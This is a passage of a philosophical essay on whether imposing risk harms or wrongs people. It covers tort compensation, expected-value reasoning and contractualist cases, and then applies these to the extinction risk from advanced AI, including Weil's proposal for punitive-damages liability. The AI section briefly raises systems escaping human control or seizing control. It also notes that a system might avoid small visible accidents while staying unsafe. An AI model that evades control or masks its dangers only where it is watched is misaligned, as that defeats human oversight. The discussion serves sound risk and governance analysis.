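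If a court waits to see whether Jones falls ill, payment will come too late to do her much good. No sum could make up for an early death, so a guarantee to compensate her if she falls ill still leaves her prospects worse than they were before the exposure. But she might have agreed beforehand to run such a small risk for a reasonable sum, so Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying her that sum now. They concede that paying her after the exposure may differ from buying her agreement in advance. Still, they think anyone who wants Jones to receive some payment has a reason to prefer McCarthy's theory and to criticize the law for requiring causation.

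This is the best case for compensating people who are put at risk, but it does not show that we should compensate them for the risk itself. Someone who accepts the predictor thesis can also support an immediate payment. The radiation is evidence that Jones may fall ill, and money will be more useful to her while she is healthy enough to enjoy it.

To separate the two explanations, suppose that a week later, before the scientists have paid Jones, a new test proves that the radiation did no damage and cannot give her cancer. McCarthy's theory seems to imply that they still owe her for the risk, because they infringed her right and a guarantee against death could not compensate her for it. But most people would probably think that the scientists no longer had a reason to pay her a substantial sum, and owed her only an apology and something for the week of worry. If so, the case for paying Jones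 depends on the harm she might still suffer, not on someone having endangered her.

McCarthy could reply that letting the debt lapse rewards the scientists for paying late. That would be a good reason to make them pay promptly, or even to fine them for the delay, but it would not show that the exposure had caused Jones a loss for them to compensate.

### Ten drivers and a common fund

Handfield and Pisciotta add a rule of their own, under which each careless person is liable for the expected harm of the risks they impose, but the money goes to those who are actually injured. In their example, ten people drive cars, and each imposes a 5 per cent risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each risk has an expected cost of $10, so each driver is liable for nine payments of $10. The drivers pay only if one of them is injured, and an injured driver receives the full $200.

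Each driver is liable for $90, so together they owe $900. With ninety separate risks of 5 per cent, we should expect four and a half injuries, which would also cost $900. The contributions therefore cover the injuries on average, but not every time. One injury would cost only $200, while six would cost $1,200, which is $300 more than the drivers owe. To pay everyone in full, the fund would have to save money when there are few injuries to spend when there are many, as an insurer does.

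This scheme comes closer to meeting the complaint about luck than either of McCarthy's first two rules. In a large enough fund, Fate and Fortune would pay the same modest amount for the same lapse, and Hurt would receive his $5 million. But Hurt would no longer have a claim against Fate in particular, so Perry would not regard the scheme as a way for injurers to repair the harm they did.

Keating accepts that drawback. He argues that most modern accidents come from organized activities, and that chance largely determines which individual causes one. So he favours enterprise liability, which charges the cost of accidents to the activity that produces them. For example, a delivery firm might pay for every injury its vans cause, whether or not the driver was careless, and spread the cost over its customers. A fund for careless drivers and a charge on the whole activity both protect people from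 ruin, and a society could adopt either without deciding whether Fortune wronged anyone.

### Ripstein's objection

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that theories of this kind avoid arbitrary luck only by giving up on explaining why people are liable only when they have been careless and why they owe the amount the victim lost. He argues that a theory of negligence should explain both.

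Careful people impose risks too, so a theory based on risk alone would seem to make them liable. It is also not always obvious who imposes a risk on whom. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a hang-glider who plans to land in a field. If someone is walking there, we could say that the pilot endangers the walker, or that the walker endangers herself by walking where people land. Handfield and Pisciotta propose settling such questions with negligence law's standard of care as the baseline, so that nobody counts as imposing a risk if nobody is careless, and if only one person is careless, he counts as imposing all of the additional risk.

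With this definition, the theory gives the right answers about careful people but does not explain why those answers are right. Ripstein asked why carelessness should matter, and Handfield and Pisciotta respond by building carelessness into the meaning of "imposing a risk". They accept that the baseline is something of a legal fiction, and that a defender of the theory still has to find a principled idea of risk that matches the legal distinction between careful and careless behaviour. Perry also has to explain why fault should matter, because he uses it to choose between Fate and Hurt.

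Their reply about the amount is better. If guaranteeing full payment is a way to compensate people for a risk, a theory of liability for risk can explain why Fate owes what Hurt lost. Where direct payment is more suitable, as they think it is for Jones, the right amount is the expected loss. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because they want a moral standard for judging and reforming the law, and do not claim to interpret the law better than their opponents do.

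Ripstein also says that when courts seem to award damages for a risk, they are really compensating for the loss of a chance. Handfield and Pisciotta see no difference between the two. If I burn your lottery ticket, we can say either that you have lost a chance of winning the jackpot or that I have exposed you to a risk of not winning it. But neither Target nor the cyclist beside Fortune had anything like a ticket that could lose its value.

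Ripstein's view better describes what courts do, and Handfield and Pisciotta largely concede this. In cases such as *Summers*, the victim had certainly suffered an injury, and the courts shifted the burden of proof onto the careless parties. The courts did not make people pay merely for endangering someone. Handfield and Pisciotta do not try to answer Ripstein's broader complaint that liability for risk would give negligence a different basis from the rest of the law.

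### An objection from Perry's premises

Perry's claim that a risk is not a harm would threaten McCarthy's theory if we added the premise that negligence law should make people pay only for harms. Handfield and Pisciotta point out that Perry deliberately does not draw this conclusion. They reject the added premise because, on McCarthy's theory, people owe compensation for infringing a right, whether or not they cause harm.

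They then raise a harder objection on Perry's behalf. If a probability that merely reflects someone's evidence is not a harm, it is unclear why imposing it should be a wrong. Appealing to objective probability would not help. If the facts had already settled the outcome, the only relevant probabilities might be zero and one, and the right against risk would add nothing to a right against harm.

They answer that judgments about conduct, unlike judgments about harm, depend on what people could have known. This knowledge has no bearing on whether Hurt has broken his back, but it does bear on whether Fate drove badly, as Steigleder would agree. Fate's driving should therefore be judged by the probability that a reasonable person in his position would have assigned, even if Fate gave the matter no thought. This standard fits the rule that nobody is liable in negligence for an accident that was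 unforeseeable at the time.

That is a good defence of the claim that imposing a risk can be wrong, but McCarthy also needs to show that imposing a risk creates a debt. He says that the person at risk is prospectively worse off, but once the danger has passed, her prospects are as good as they were. If I endangered you last week and offer you $10 now, when we both know that you lost nothing, the money looks more like a gift than compensation.

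### Paying twice

If you had one right against being put at risk and another against being harmed, I might seem to owe you compensation for infringing each. Suppose I expose you to a 10 per cent risk of losing $100. I pay you $10 for the risk, and another $100 if the loss occurs. On average I pay $20 for a risk with an expected cost of $10. Counting both risk harm and outcome harm results in the same doubling.

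The $10 was full compensation only because you might lose $100 and have to bear the loss yourself. If I also promise to cover the loss, you no longer run any financial risk, so the $10 compensates you for nothing. Deducting it from the later payment would not help much, because I would still pay $10 now and have a one-in-ten chance of paying another $90. That comes to $19 on average, the same figure that absorption gives for a 10 per cent risk of a harm of 100.

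McCarthy agrees that paying twice would be absurd, and he avoids it by denying that you have a separate right not to be harmed. If I knowingly harm you, I impose a risk of harm on you with a probability of one, so he thinks the right against risk already covers the case. But this makes it hard to explain what is special about Hurt's complaint. On this view, Fate infringed the same right for Hurt as for everyone else he endangered that morning, and Hurt's broken back affects only how Fate must compensate for the infringement.

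We can keep both rights and avoid paying twice if we drop the assumption that infringing a right always creates a debt equal to the expected harm. People would owe compensation only for losses, while someone who endangered another person without causing a loss might owe her an apology or, in a serious case like Roulette, a token award. On this view, Fate owes Hurt $5 million, and Fortune owes the cyclist beside him at most an apology.

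## Risk as a guide to action only

Fate and Fortune find out what they owe only after the traffic has or hasn't slowed, but each has to decide beforehand whether to look at the shop window. Someone who accepts the predictor thesis therefore needs a way to choose under uncertainty that does not treat risk as bad in itself. The obvious rule is to minimize expected harm or, if an act also has benefits, to maximize expected value. Expected value is calculated like expected harm, but it includes the benefits of each possible outcome as well as the harms. Only the harms and benefits have values in this sum, and their probabilities determine how much each one counts.

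### Acting before anything has happened

The rule supports precautions. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a region where we should expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. The extra hundred deaths would be actual harms, and they are reason enough for the law. We don't also have to suppose that people who drive home safely without a belt have been harmed.

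Prohibitions work the same way. If 600 people each played Shooter's game once, about a hundred housemates would die. Nobody can pick out those hundred games in advance, so the law has to forbid all 600. The rule also justifies sending a lifeboat to a yacht whose crew has stopped answering the radio, even if the only problem turns out to be a broken radio.

Hansson contrasts this rule with actualism, the view that an act's value depends on its actual results. Suppose an engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport crosses it. There is a 50 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, but it holds. Actualism implies that she was right, which few people would accept, and it could not have helped her decide. Someone who accepts the predictor thesis can say that she decided badly but harmed nobody.

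Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, argues that imposing a risk and imposing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times. Before a journey, a driver can only risk hitting someone, and afterwards he either has or has not. He therefore cannot use a requirement of harm to decide which journeys to make. Fried separates the question of what people may do from the question of who pays for injuries. For useful but risky activities, Fried thinks comparing costs and benefits is the only worked-out way to decide what people may do. People who count only actual harm can accept this separation, and use expected harm to decide what people may do and actual harm to decide who pays.

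The seat-belt example is persuasive partly because so many people drive that a hundred expected deaths in a year will mean roughly a hundred actual deaths. Hansson points out that this does not hold for a single decision. If one option carries a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills fifty people, and another carries a 0.1 probability of an accident that kills one, the expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1. The rule favours the first option, but most likely nobody will die either way. If risk matters only as evidence of harms that will occur, it may seem odd to worry about deaths that probably won't happen.

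The usual defence of the rule starts from conditions on consistent choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. One is the sure thing principle. If you ought to take the coast road supposing that it rains, and also supposing that it does not, and you cannot affect the weather, then you ought to take the coast road. If your choices satisfy a full set of such conditions, we can assign values to outcomes so that you always choose the act with the highest expected value. This defence applies to a single choice as well as to repeated ones, and it does not require us to assign a separate value to being at risk.

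The rule is less secure when probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. It recommends risking great gains at arbitrarily long odds for the sake of enormous ones, recommends passing up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This is a problem for everyone who makes decisions, including those who think risk is a harm.

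### Jackson's drug case

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that shows what a rule for uncertain choices has to do. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the condition but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Either B or C is in fact the best drug, so Jill can be certain that A is not. Yet she clearly ought to prescribe A. The Stanford Encyclopedia assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0, while A's is 90.

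Jill would go wrong if she used probabilities only to guess which drug was in fact best. She would then prefer B, which has a 50 per cent chance of being the best drug, to A, which has none. She also has to consider how bad a mistake would be. Prescribing A is certain to leave John 10 short of the best result, while prescribing B has an even chance of leaving him 200 short, an average shortfall of 100.

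This reasoning gives risk no weight of its own. The sum includes values for a death, a cure and a partial cure, but none for John's having been in danger. If Jill prescribed B and it cured him, the result would have a value of 100, just as if she had known that B was safe, but her choice would still have been bad. Similarly, storm warnings matter only because storms are harmful, but a captain who ignores one makes a bad decision even if the crossing is calm.

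A critic might reply that if Jill acted wrongly even though John recovered, only the risk could have made her act wrong. One answer is to keep a purely fact-relative standard of right action and treat expected value as a decision procedure. On this view, Jill did the right thing by prescribing B but deserves blame for how she chose. This answer resembles Hurd's separation of acts and agents, but it is awkward here because a doctor who follows the procedure deliberately prescribes a drug that she knows is the wrong one.

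It seems better to say that Jill breached an evidence-relative duty but not a fact-relative one. The predictor thesis can explain the evidence-relative duty, since the duty's purpose is still to prevent harm. But if the thesis is right, Jill does not owe this duty to John, and he has no complaint of his own if she prescribes B and he recovers.

Feldman (2006) objects in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that expected value is even harder to work out than actual value. Doctors in the United States could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in countless combinations, and Jill would need the value and probability of every possible outcome of each. Feldman is right that nobody could do this, but Jill does not need exact figures to choose among Jackson's three drugs. With the values above, B would be better than A only if she were more than 95 per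 cent sure that B was the cure, and she is far less sure than that. Jackson's case also raises a different difficulty from Feldman's, because "prescribe the best drug" would be useless advice to Jill even if she could calculate anything instantly.

### Whose complaint counts

Adding up expected harms can have implausible implications when the harms are very unequal. In an example of T. M. Scanlon's, Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people are watching, their annoyance adds up to more than his pain, which implies that we should leave him there. But surely we should free him. Scanlon's contractualism avoids this conclusion by comparing individual complaints. No single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's, so the number of viewers does not matter.

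This method is harder to apply when many people each bear a small risk. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a series of cases that Michael Otsuka devised. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen, and the government can contain it in two ways. The first will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg. The second will place every Californian under a giant roulette wheel that kills exactly one of them at random. Otsuka's example has forty million Californians, but this report uses one million for simplicity.

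Before the wheel spins, each Californian can complain only of a one-in-a-million chance of death. People accept risks of about that size when they cross the road, and Bob's complaint about losing his leg is far stronger. If these are the complaints we should compare, the government should spin the wheel, which will kill someone to save Bob's leg.

Otsuka argues instead in *Risking Life and Limb* that we should discount a complaint against a harm by the chance that someone will suffer it, rather than by the chance that a particular person will. The wheel is certain to kill someone, though we don't know whom, so the complaint against death keeps its full strength and outweighs Bob's.

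In another of Otsuka's cases, guns replace the wheel. Each gun points at one Californian and has a one-in-a-million chance of firing, independently of the others. With a million guns, the chance that none fires is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that someone dies is about 63 per cent. Steuwer adds a case in which the risks are perfectly correlated. A gas drifting over California has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone there.

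| Source of the risk | Each person's chance of death | Chance that someone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 |
| Independent guns | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Someone who minimizes expected harm will treat the three cases alike and let Bob lose his leg, because one expected death is worse than a lost leg. Someone who compares each person's complaint before the event will also treat the cases alike, but will save the leg. Otsuka's discount seems to distinguish the cases. A 63 per cent chance of a death still looks worse than the certain loss of a leg, but the complaint against the gas shrinks to a millionth of its full strength, so Bob's complaint is stronger.

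Steuwer thinks this is a serious difficulty. The guns have a 26 per cent chance of killing at least two people and an 8 per cent chance of killing at least three. If we look only at the chance that someone dies, we ignore any deaths after the first, although each is just as bad for the person who dies. We could treat the gas like the wheel by adding up a million tiny complaints, but then it is hard to see why we can't add up the football fans' complaints too.

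Otsuka might not accept this verdict on the gas. He also argues that we still have a case for preventing the greatest expected harm when we don't know who the victims will be or how many there will be. Francis (2024) notes in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that none of Otsuka's cases has only a small chance that anybody is harmed, so it is unclear what he would say.

Francis proposes a way to add up risks of death without adding up trivial annoyances. Suppose we can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. The expected deaths are 100 Texans and 800 New Yorkers. Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers, because even a tiny risk of death should count against a certain death. Missing part of a football match should not count against severe pain, even if the person is certain to miss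 it. This approach would suit someone who accepts the predictor thesis, since what a person stands to lose determines whether her complaint counts, and the probability affects only how much it adds.

### Frick's defence of the earlier standpoint

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends comparing people's prospects before the event. In his main example, as Rüger reports it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), a million children will all die of a virus unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second independently gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of no protection, so we should expect about a thousand children to die if we use it.

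If we choose the second vaccine, someone will almost certainly die. Even discounted by the chance that someone will die, the complaint against death is stronger than any child's complaint about a leg. On this reasoning, we should choose the first vaccine, which paralyses one leg in each of a million children. Frick asks us to consider one child, Ann, and to choose only for her sake. Rüger gives life in full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to Ann and the second 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was in their best interest when we had to choose. Scanlon used to judge principles by their outcomes, but he has changed his position and credits Frick's work.

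Frick thinks some deaths are harder to justify than others. A third vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children but would certainly fail the other thousand, whom we can identify by their genes. He calls these children "doomed" and those who die after receiving the second vaccine "luckless". Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, but he prefers the first to the third because the doomed children can object that the third was never in their interest.

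Rüger objects that this makes too much depend on whether we can identify the victims. Suppose we have tested the children and know that exactly a thousand carry the gene, but a computer failure has destroyed the list. Each child's chance of dying is now 0.1 per cent on our evidence, so Frick has to permit the third vaccine, although the same children would still die.

In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass, and the other twenty-five are made of glass that stops bullets but cracks when hit, disfiguring the person inside. The villain will either shoot at Zeta's box, killing her, or shoot at the other twenty-five, lowering each of those hostages' wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If we can see Zeta, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected wellbeing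 is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies that we should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. It is hard to see why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable.

Steuwer takes a position between Otsuka's and Frick's. If a gene determines which child will die, Steuwer holds that this child already exists and faces certain death, so we should give her complaint its full weight even if we cannot name her. If the outcome is open, as with the roulette wheel, no particular person is certain to die, and Steuwer would let the government spin the wheel. Anyone who accepts Perry's argument from knowledge has reason to agree with Steuwer about the gene, because our ignorance of who will die does not help the child who will. But whether we may use Frick's second vaccine would then depend on whether something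 had already determined which children it would fail, which doctors may be unable to find out.

Frick's view may be compatible with the predictor thesis, even though it allows nearly a million children to complain about a death that most of them will never suffer. Each complaint gets its strength from the death that the child might suffer, so the probability may still serve only as a forecast. The predictor thesis does conflict with Suikkanen's proposal in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, which weighs both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. That proposal therefore needs an answer to the worry about double counting.

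Minimizing expected harm gives plausible answers about both Bob's leg and the second vaccine. On Rüger's values, the children lose 10,000 units of wellbeing in expectation with the second vaccine and two million with the first. But the rule favours the third vaccine over the first for the same reason, while Frick thinks we owe something more to children we know are doomed. He also defends some priority for identified people in public health in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, where the choice is between treating people who already have AIDS and preventing a larger number of future deaths.

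That priority is hard to defend when the numbers are very unequal. Francis imagines that a lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, and that we can save either those 800 or one identified man, Ted. Ted faces certain death, while each New Yorker faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk, so comparing individual complaints before the lottery favours Ted. Frick agrees that we should save the 800, but replies that individual complaints are only one part of morality, alongside reasons to make people better off. Francis answers that if those other reasons can explain when many small risks outweigh one certain death, we may not need to compare complaints as well.

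*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the earlier standpoint also cannot explain why victims of permissible but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. If a vaccine that killed a child was in the child's best interest beforehand, Frick's argument offers the family nothing beyond that justification. People who think debts arise from actual harm can say that the family is owed something because the child died.

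### What expected harm leaves out

Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so the rule requires the manager to send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him, because imposing so much danger on one man would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

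The denier can answer that ten people are likely to die if the manager refuses, and that they have rights too. Their deaths would be just as bad even if the danger were spread so widely that each neighbour's risk was small. If we still think ordering a man to his probable death is worse than allowing gas to drift over a town, that may be because using someone in this way is an especially serious wrong. A rule could give such wrongs extra weight and still use probabilities only to predict them.

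Expected harm also ignores who benefits. Hansson imagines a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the harm to health, but the people living nearby bear all of the harm and receive little of the money. The denier can object to this without treating risk as a harm. Some neighbours will fall ill while people elsewhere grow richer, and we can give more weight to harms that fall on people who gain little, or make the factory pay for them. The rule then needs a principle of fair distribution, but that principle still applies to illness and money rather than to risk.

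The denier can treat consent in much the same way. Hansson says it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune. A climber who accepts the dangers of a mountain and falls has less to complain about than a walker she knocks off the path. The denier can therefore count a harm differently depending on whether the victim agreed to risk it. Expected harm then becomes something closer to expected wrongful harm, and a risk that never materializes still has no weight.

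Fairness in the chances themselves is harder to account for. Suppose a man and a woman will each die without a drug, and there is only one dose. The hospital tosses a coin weighted nine to one in favour of men, and the woman wins anyway. She has lost nothing, but it is natural to say that the hospital treated her unfairly by giving her the worse chance.

Expected utility theory can accommodate that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a version by Stefánsson and Bradley in which the description of an outcome includes the chances that people faced. An outcome in which someone faces serious danger and escapes unharmed could then be worse than one in which she was never in danger. But someone who accepts the predictor thesis cannot give chances a value of their own in this way. He can say that the weighted coin insults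 women however it lands, or that a hospital that keeps using it will let nine women die for every man. He still has to deny that the worse chance in itself gave this woman anything to complain about.

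## What is left of the objection to risky AI development

Some critics of AI companies complain that a few people are setting the odds for everyone else, much like the complaint made on behalf of the woman who won the hospital's weighted toss. They fear that companies will build systems far more capable than people, fail to give them safe goals and lose control of them, and that every human may die as a result. It is easy to confuse the objection that building such systems may do enormous harm with the objection that it already wrongs the people it endangers, whatever happens later.

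Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, makes the first objection. The researcher thinks it could be "more likely than not" that humanity will lose all power over its future and die out, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes both objections. He imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that it would be immoral of Altman "to risk my life without my informed consent".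 The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP in February 2026 that governments should not let companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Forster reports in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

Hurd, Perry and Rowe defend their views in works that are not about AI, so what those views imply here is an inference. The no-harm thesis is compatible with both objections, since Perry and Rowe allow that a harmless risk can still wrong someone. The no-wrong thesis rules out the second objection. The predictor thesis also rules out the second but not the first, because the first is a forecast of deaths.

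The risk from AI is not strictly a pure risk, because many people know about it. Someone who lies awake worrying about it, or gives up a career because of it, has suffered actual harm. But Häggström could make the same complaint on behalf of a farmer who has never heard of AI.

### How much depends on the estimate

If only the first objection remains, the case against building advanced AI depends heavily on the probability of extinction. For eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Häggström calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not rest his case on that figure, because he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

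Estimates differ widely. Häggström puts the current risk well above 10 per cent, and he reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Not all of these figures are estimates of extinction, since a catastrophe might leave many survivors, but the table treats each one as a probability of extinction.

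| Probability | Expected deaths | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 billion | Top of Amodei's range in 2023 |
| 3% | 240 million | Median AI specialist, 2022 |
| 1% | 80 million | Illustration |
| 0.38% | about 30 million | Median superforecaster, 2022 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | Häggström's illustration |

Nobody has built a system of this kind before, so the risk figures measure what people believe on the evidence they have, rather than how often past systems caused disasters. The predictor thesis can work with such figures, but someone who relies on it still has to decide whose beliefs to use. One option is to average them, but then the high estimates dominate. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that the risk is one in a million and 1 per cent confident that it is one in ten. Your overall estimate is about one in a thousand, which is eight million expected deaths. To get close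 to the 8,000 expected deaths implied by a one-in-a-million risk, you would have to be far more than 99 per cent confident that the pessimists are wrong.

The second objection depends less on how likely the harm is. It does not apply to every risk, since Häggström would not mind if the taxi driver took a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup> without asking. But a 1 per cent chance of a crash rather than 3 hardly changes whether the driver should have asked before jumping the bridge.

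Counting future generations could make the sum much larger. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of ten billion lives instead of 8,000. Someone who counts only actual harm to people has a reason to leave future generations out, because a person who never exists is not worse off than she was or would have been. He could hold that a future without people is bad even though it is bad for no one, but he would then be counting something other than harm.

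### Benefits and rivals

Expected benefits belong in the same sum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose view Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other threats. Suppose those threats have a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, and AI would reduce this to 2 per cent but add a 2 per cent risk of its own. Building AI would then lower the total risk from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent, and so prevent 80 million expected deaths. Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after thirty-five releases.

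The choice may also be between building AI now and building it later. Suppose AI would save ten million lives a year through better medicine, and a two-year delay would let researchers halve the risk of extinction. The delay would lead to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the risk is now 1 per cent, waiting would save 40 million lives in expectation and would be worth it. If the risk is now 0.1 per cent, waiting would save only four million. People with the same values could therefore disagree about whether to delay because they estimate the risk differently.

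Developers also have rivals. Häggström suggests that some developers reason that somebody else will build advanced AI if they don't, or that it would be safer in their hands. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent whether or not a particular company takes part, its taking part adds no expected deaths. If its caution would lower the chance to 9 per cent, taking part prevents 80 million expected deaths. The first objection can therefore give a single company a reason to take part.

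Every company can say the same, though, and together they may create a danger that none of them would face alone. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and denies that explaining the behaviour excuses it. Someone who relies on expected harm can agree that the companies should stop if they can stop together, and that governments should make them stop. But he has little basis for objecting to one company that has tried to arrange a joint stop and failed. Someone who accepts the second objection can still say that the company has no right to risk other people's lives, just as the first of two assassins has no right to shoot a man whom the second would have shot anyway.

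### If nothing happens

Suppose the developers go ahead despite a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and everyone survives and prospers. On the no-wrong thesis, none of the eight billion people they endangered has a complaint. The developers may still be culpable, to a degree that depends on what they believed. A developer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and carried on for the money is very culpable. One who sincerely and reasonably believed that her work made extinction less likely may not be culpable at all.

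Something similar happened on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Häggström recounts that physicists there worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the first test in July 1945 without knowing, as we now do, that it could not have ignited the atmosphere.

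Hurd's view implies that the test wronged nobody by endangering them, though those who ordered it may have been reckless. Bowen's Safety Condition seems to have the same result, even though he rejects the no-wrong thesis, because if the laws of nature ruled out ignition, it happened in no close possible world. To say that the project wronged everyone, we would need a duty that depends on the evidence, like the one Steigleder defends.

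Surviving advanced AI might resemble the bomb test, if systems of this kind were never going to turn against people, for reasons that nobody yet understands. Or it might resemble Roulette, if an engineer happened to notice a dangerous model the day before its release. Bowen could say that the developers violated people's rights only in the second case, but the survivors might never find out which case they were in.

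### If everyone dies

If the gamble fails, even Hurd would say that the developers wronged everyone they killed. But nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages, so a developer has no reason to fear a lawsuit over extinction, however large the damages. He does have reason to fear his own death, but that is only one of the eight billion deaths he risks causing, and he might accept a small chance of it in return for great wealth.

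Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. These catastrophes need not involve extinction. He points out in Noema that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company would have no financial reason to avoid further harm.

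Weil's solution is to make AI companies pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its maker can pay for, and that harm is connected to a much larger danger, a court would add punitive damages for the danger. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says the goal is for companies to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

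For example, suppose a system has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, those deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, which no company could pay, and the expected loss is $100 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident, and that the catastrophe would not happen before the accident. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages for the accident, the company would pay an extra $100 million on average, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the flaw.

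The company would be paying for deaths that never occurred. Someone who accepts the predictor thesis can still support the award, because it is meant to prevent future deaths and a forecast of those deaths determines its size. Like McCarthy's natural lottery, the scheme lets luck determine which of two equally dangerous companies has to pay. The victim of the accident would also receive two hundred times her loss, unless the court sent most of the money elsewhere.

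### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts might not allow such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensatory damages exceeded single digits. The ratio in the example is 200 to 1.

Damages also become too large to pay as the risk grows. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. If a court could charge for that risk only after a smaller accident, and the accident had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $8 trillion, which would bankrupt the company. At a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the expected loss is $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. If the pessimists are even roughly right, damages cannot make developers bear the full expected cost of what they do, and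 forbidding it would be the more natural response.

Weil himself discusses several other difficulties in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He accepts that liability has trouble with dangers that are unlikely to be preceded by a smaller incident, since there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages. He also accepts that it would not be feasible to hold a leading company liable for harm its rivals cause by hurrying in response to its progress.

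A company might also train its systems not to cause the small, visible accidents that serve as warnings, without making them any safer in a situation where they could seize control. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil grants that this is a problem and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger danger. That is the right thing to measure, but a court would need to know a great deal about AI to measure it.

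Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem. Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But regulators can stop a company before it harms anyone, which matters more if the first serious accident may be one we can't recover from.

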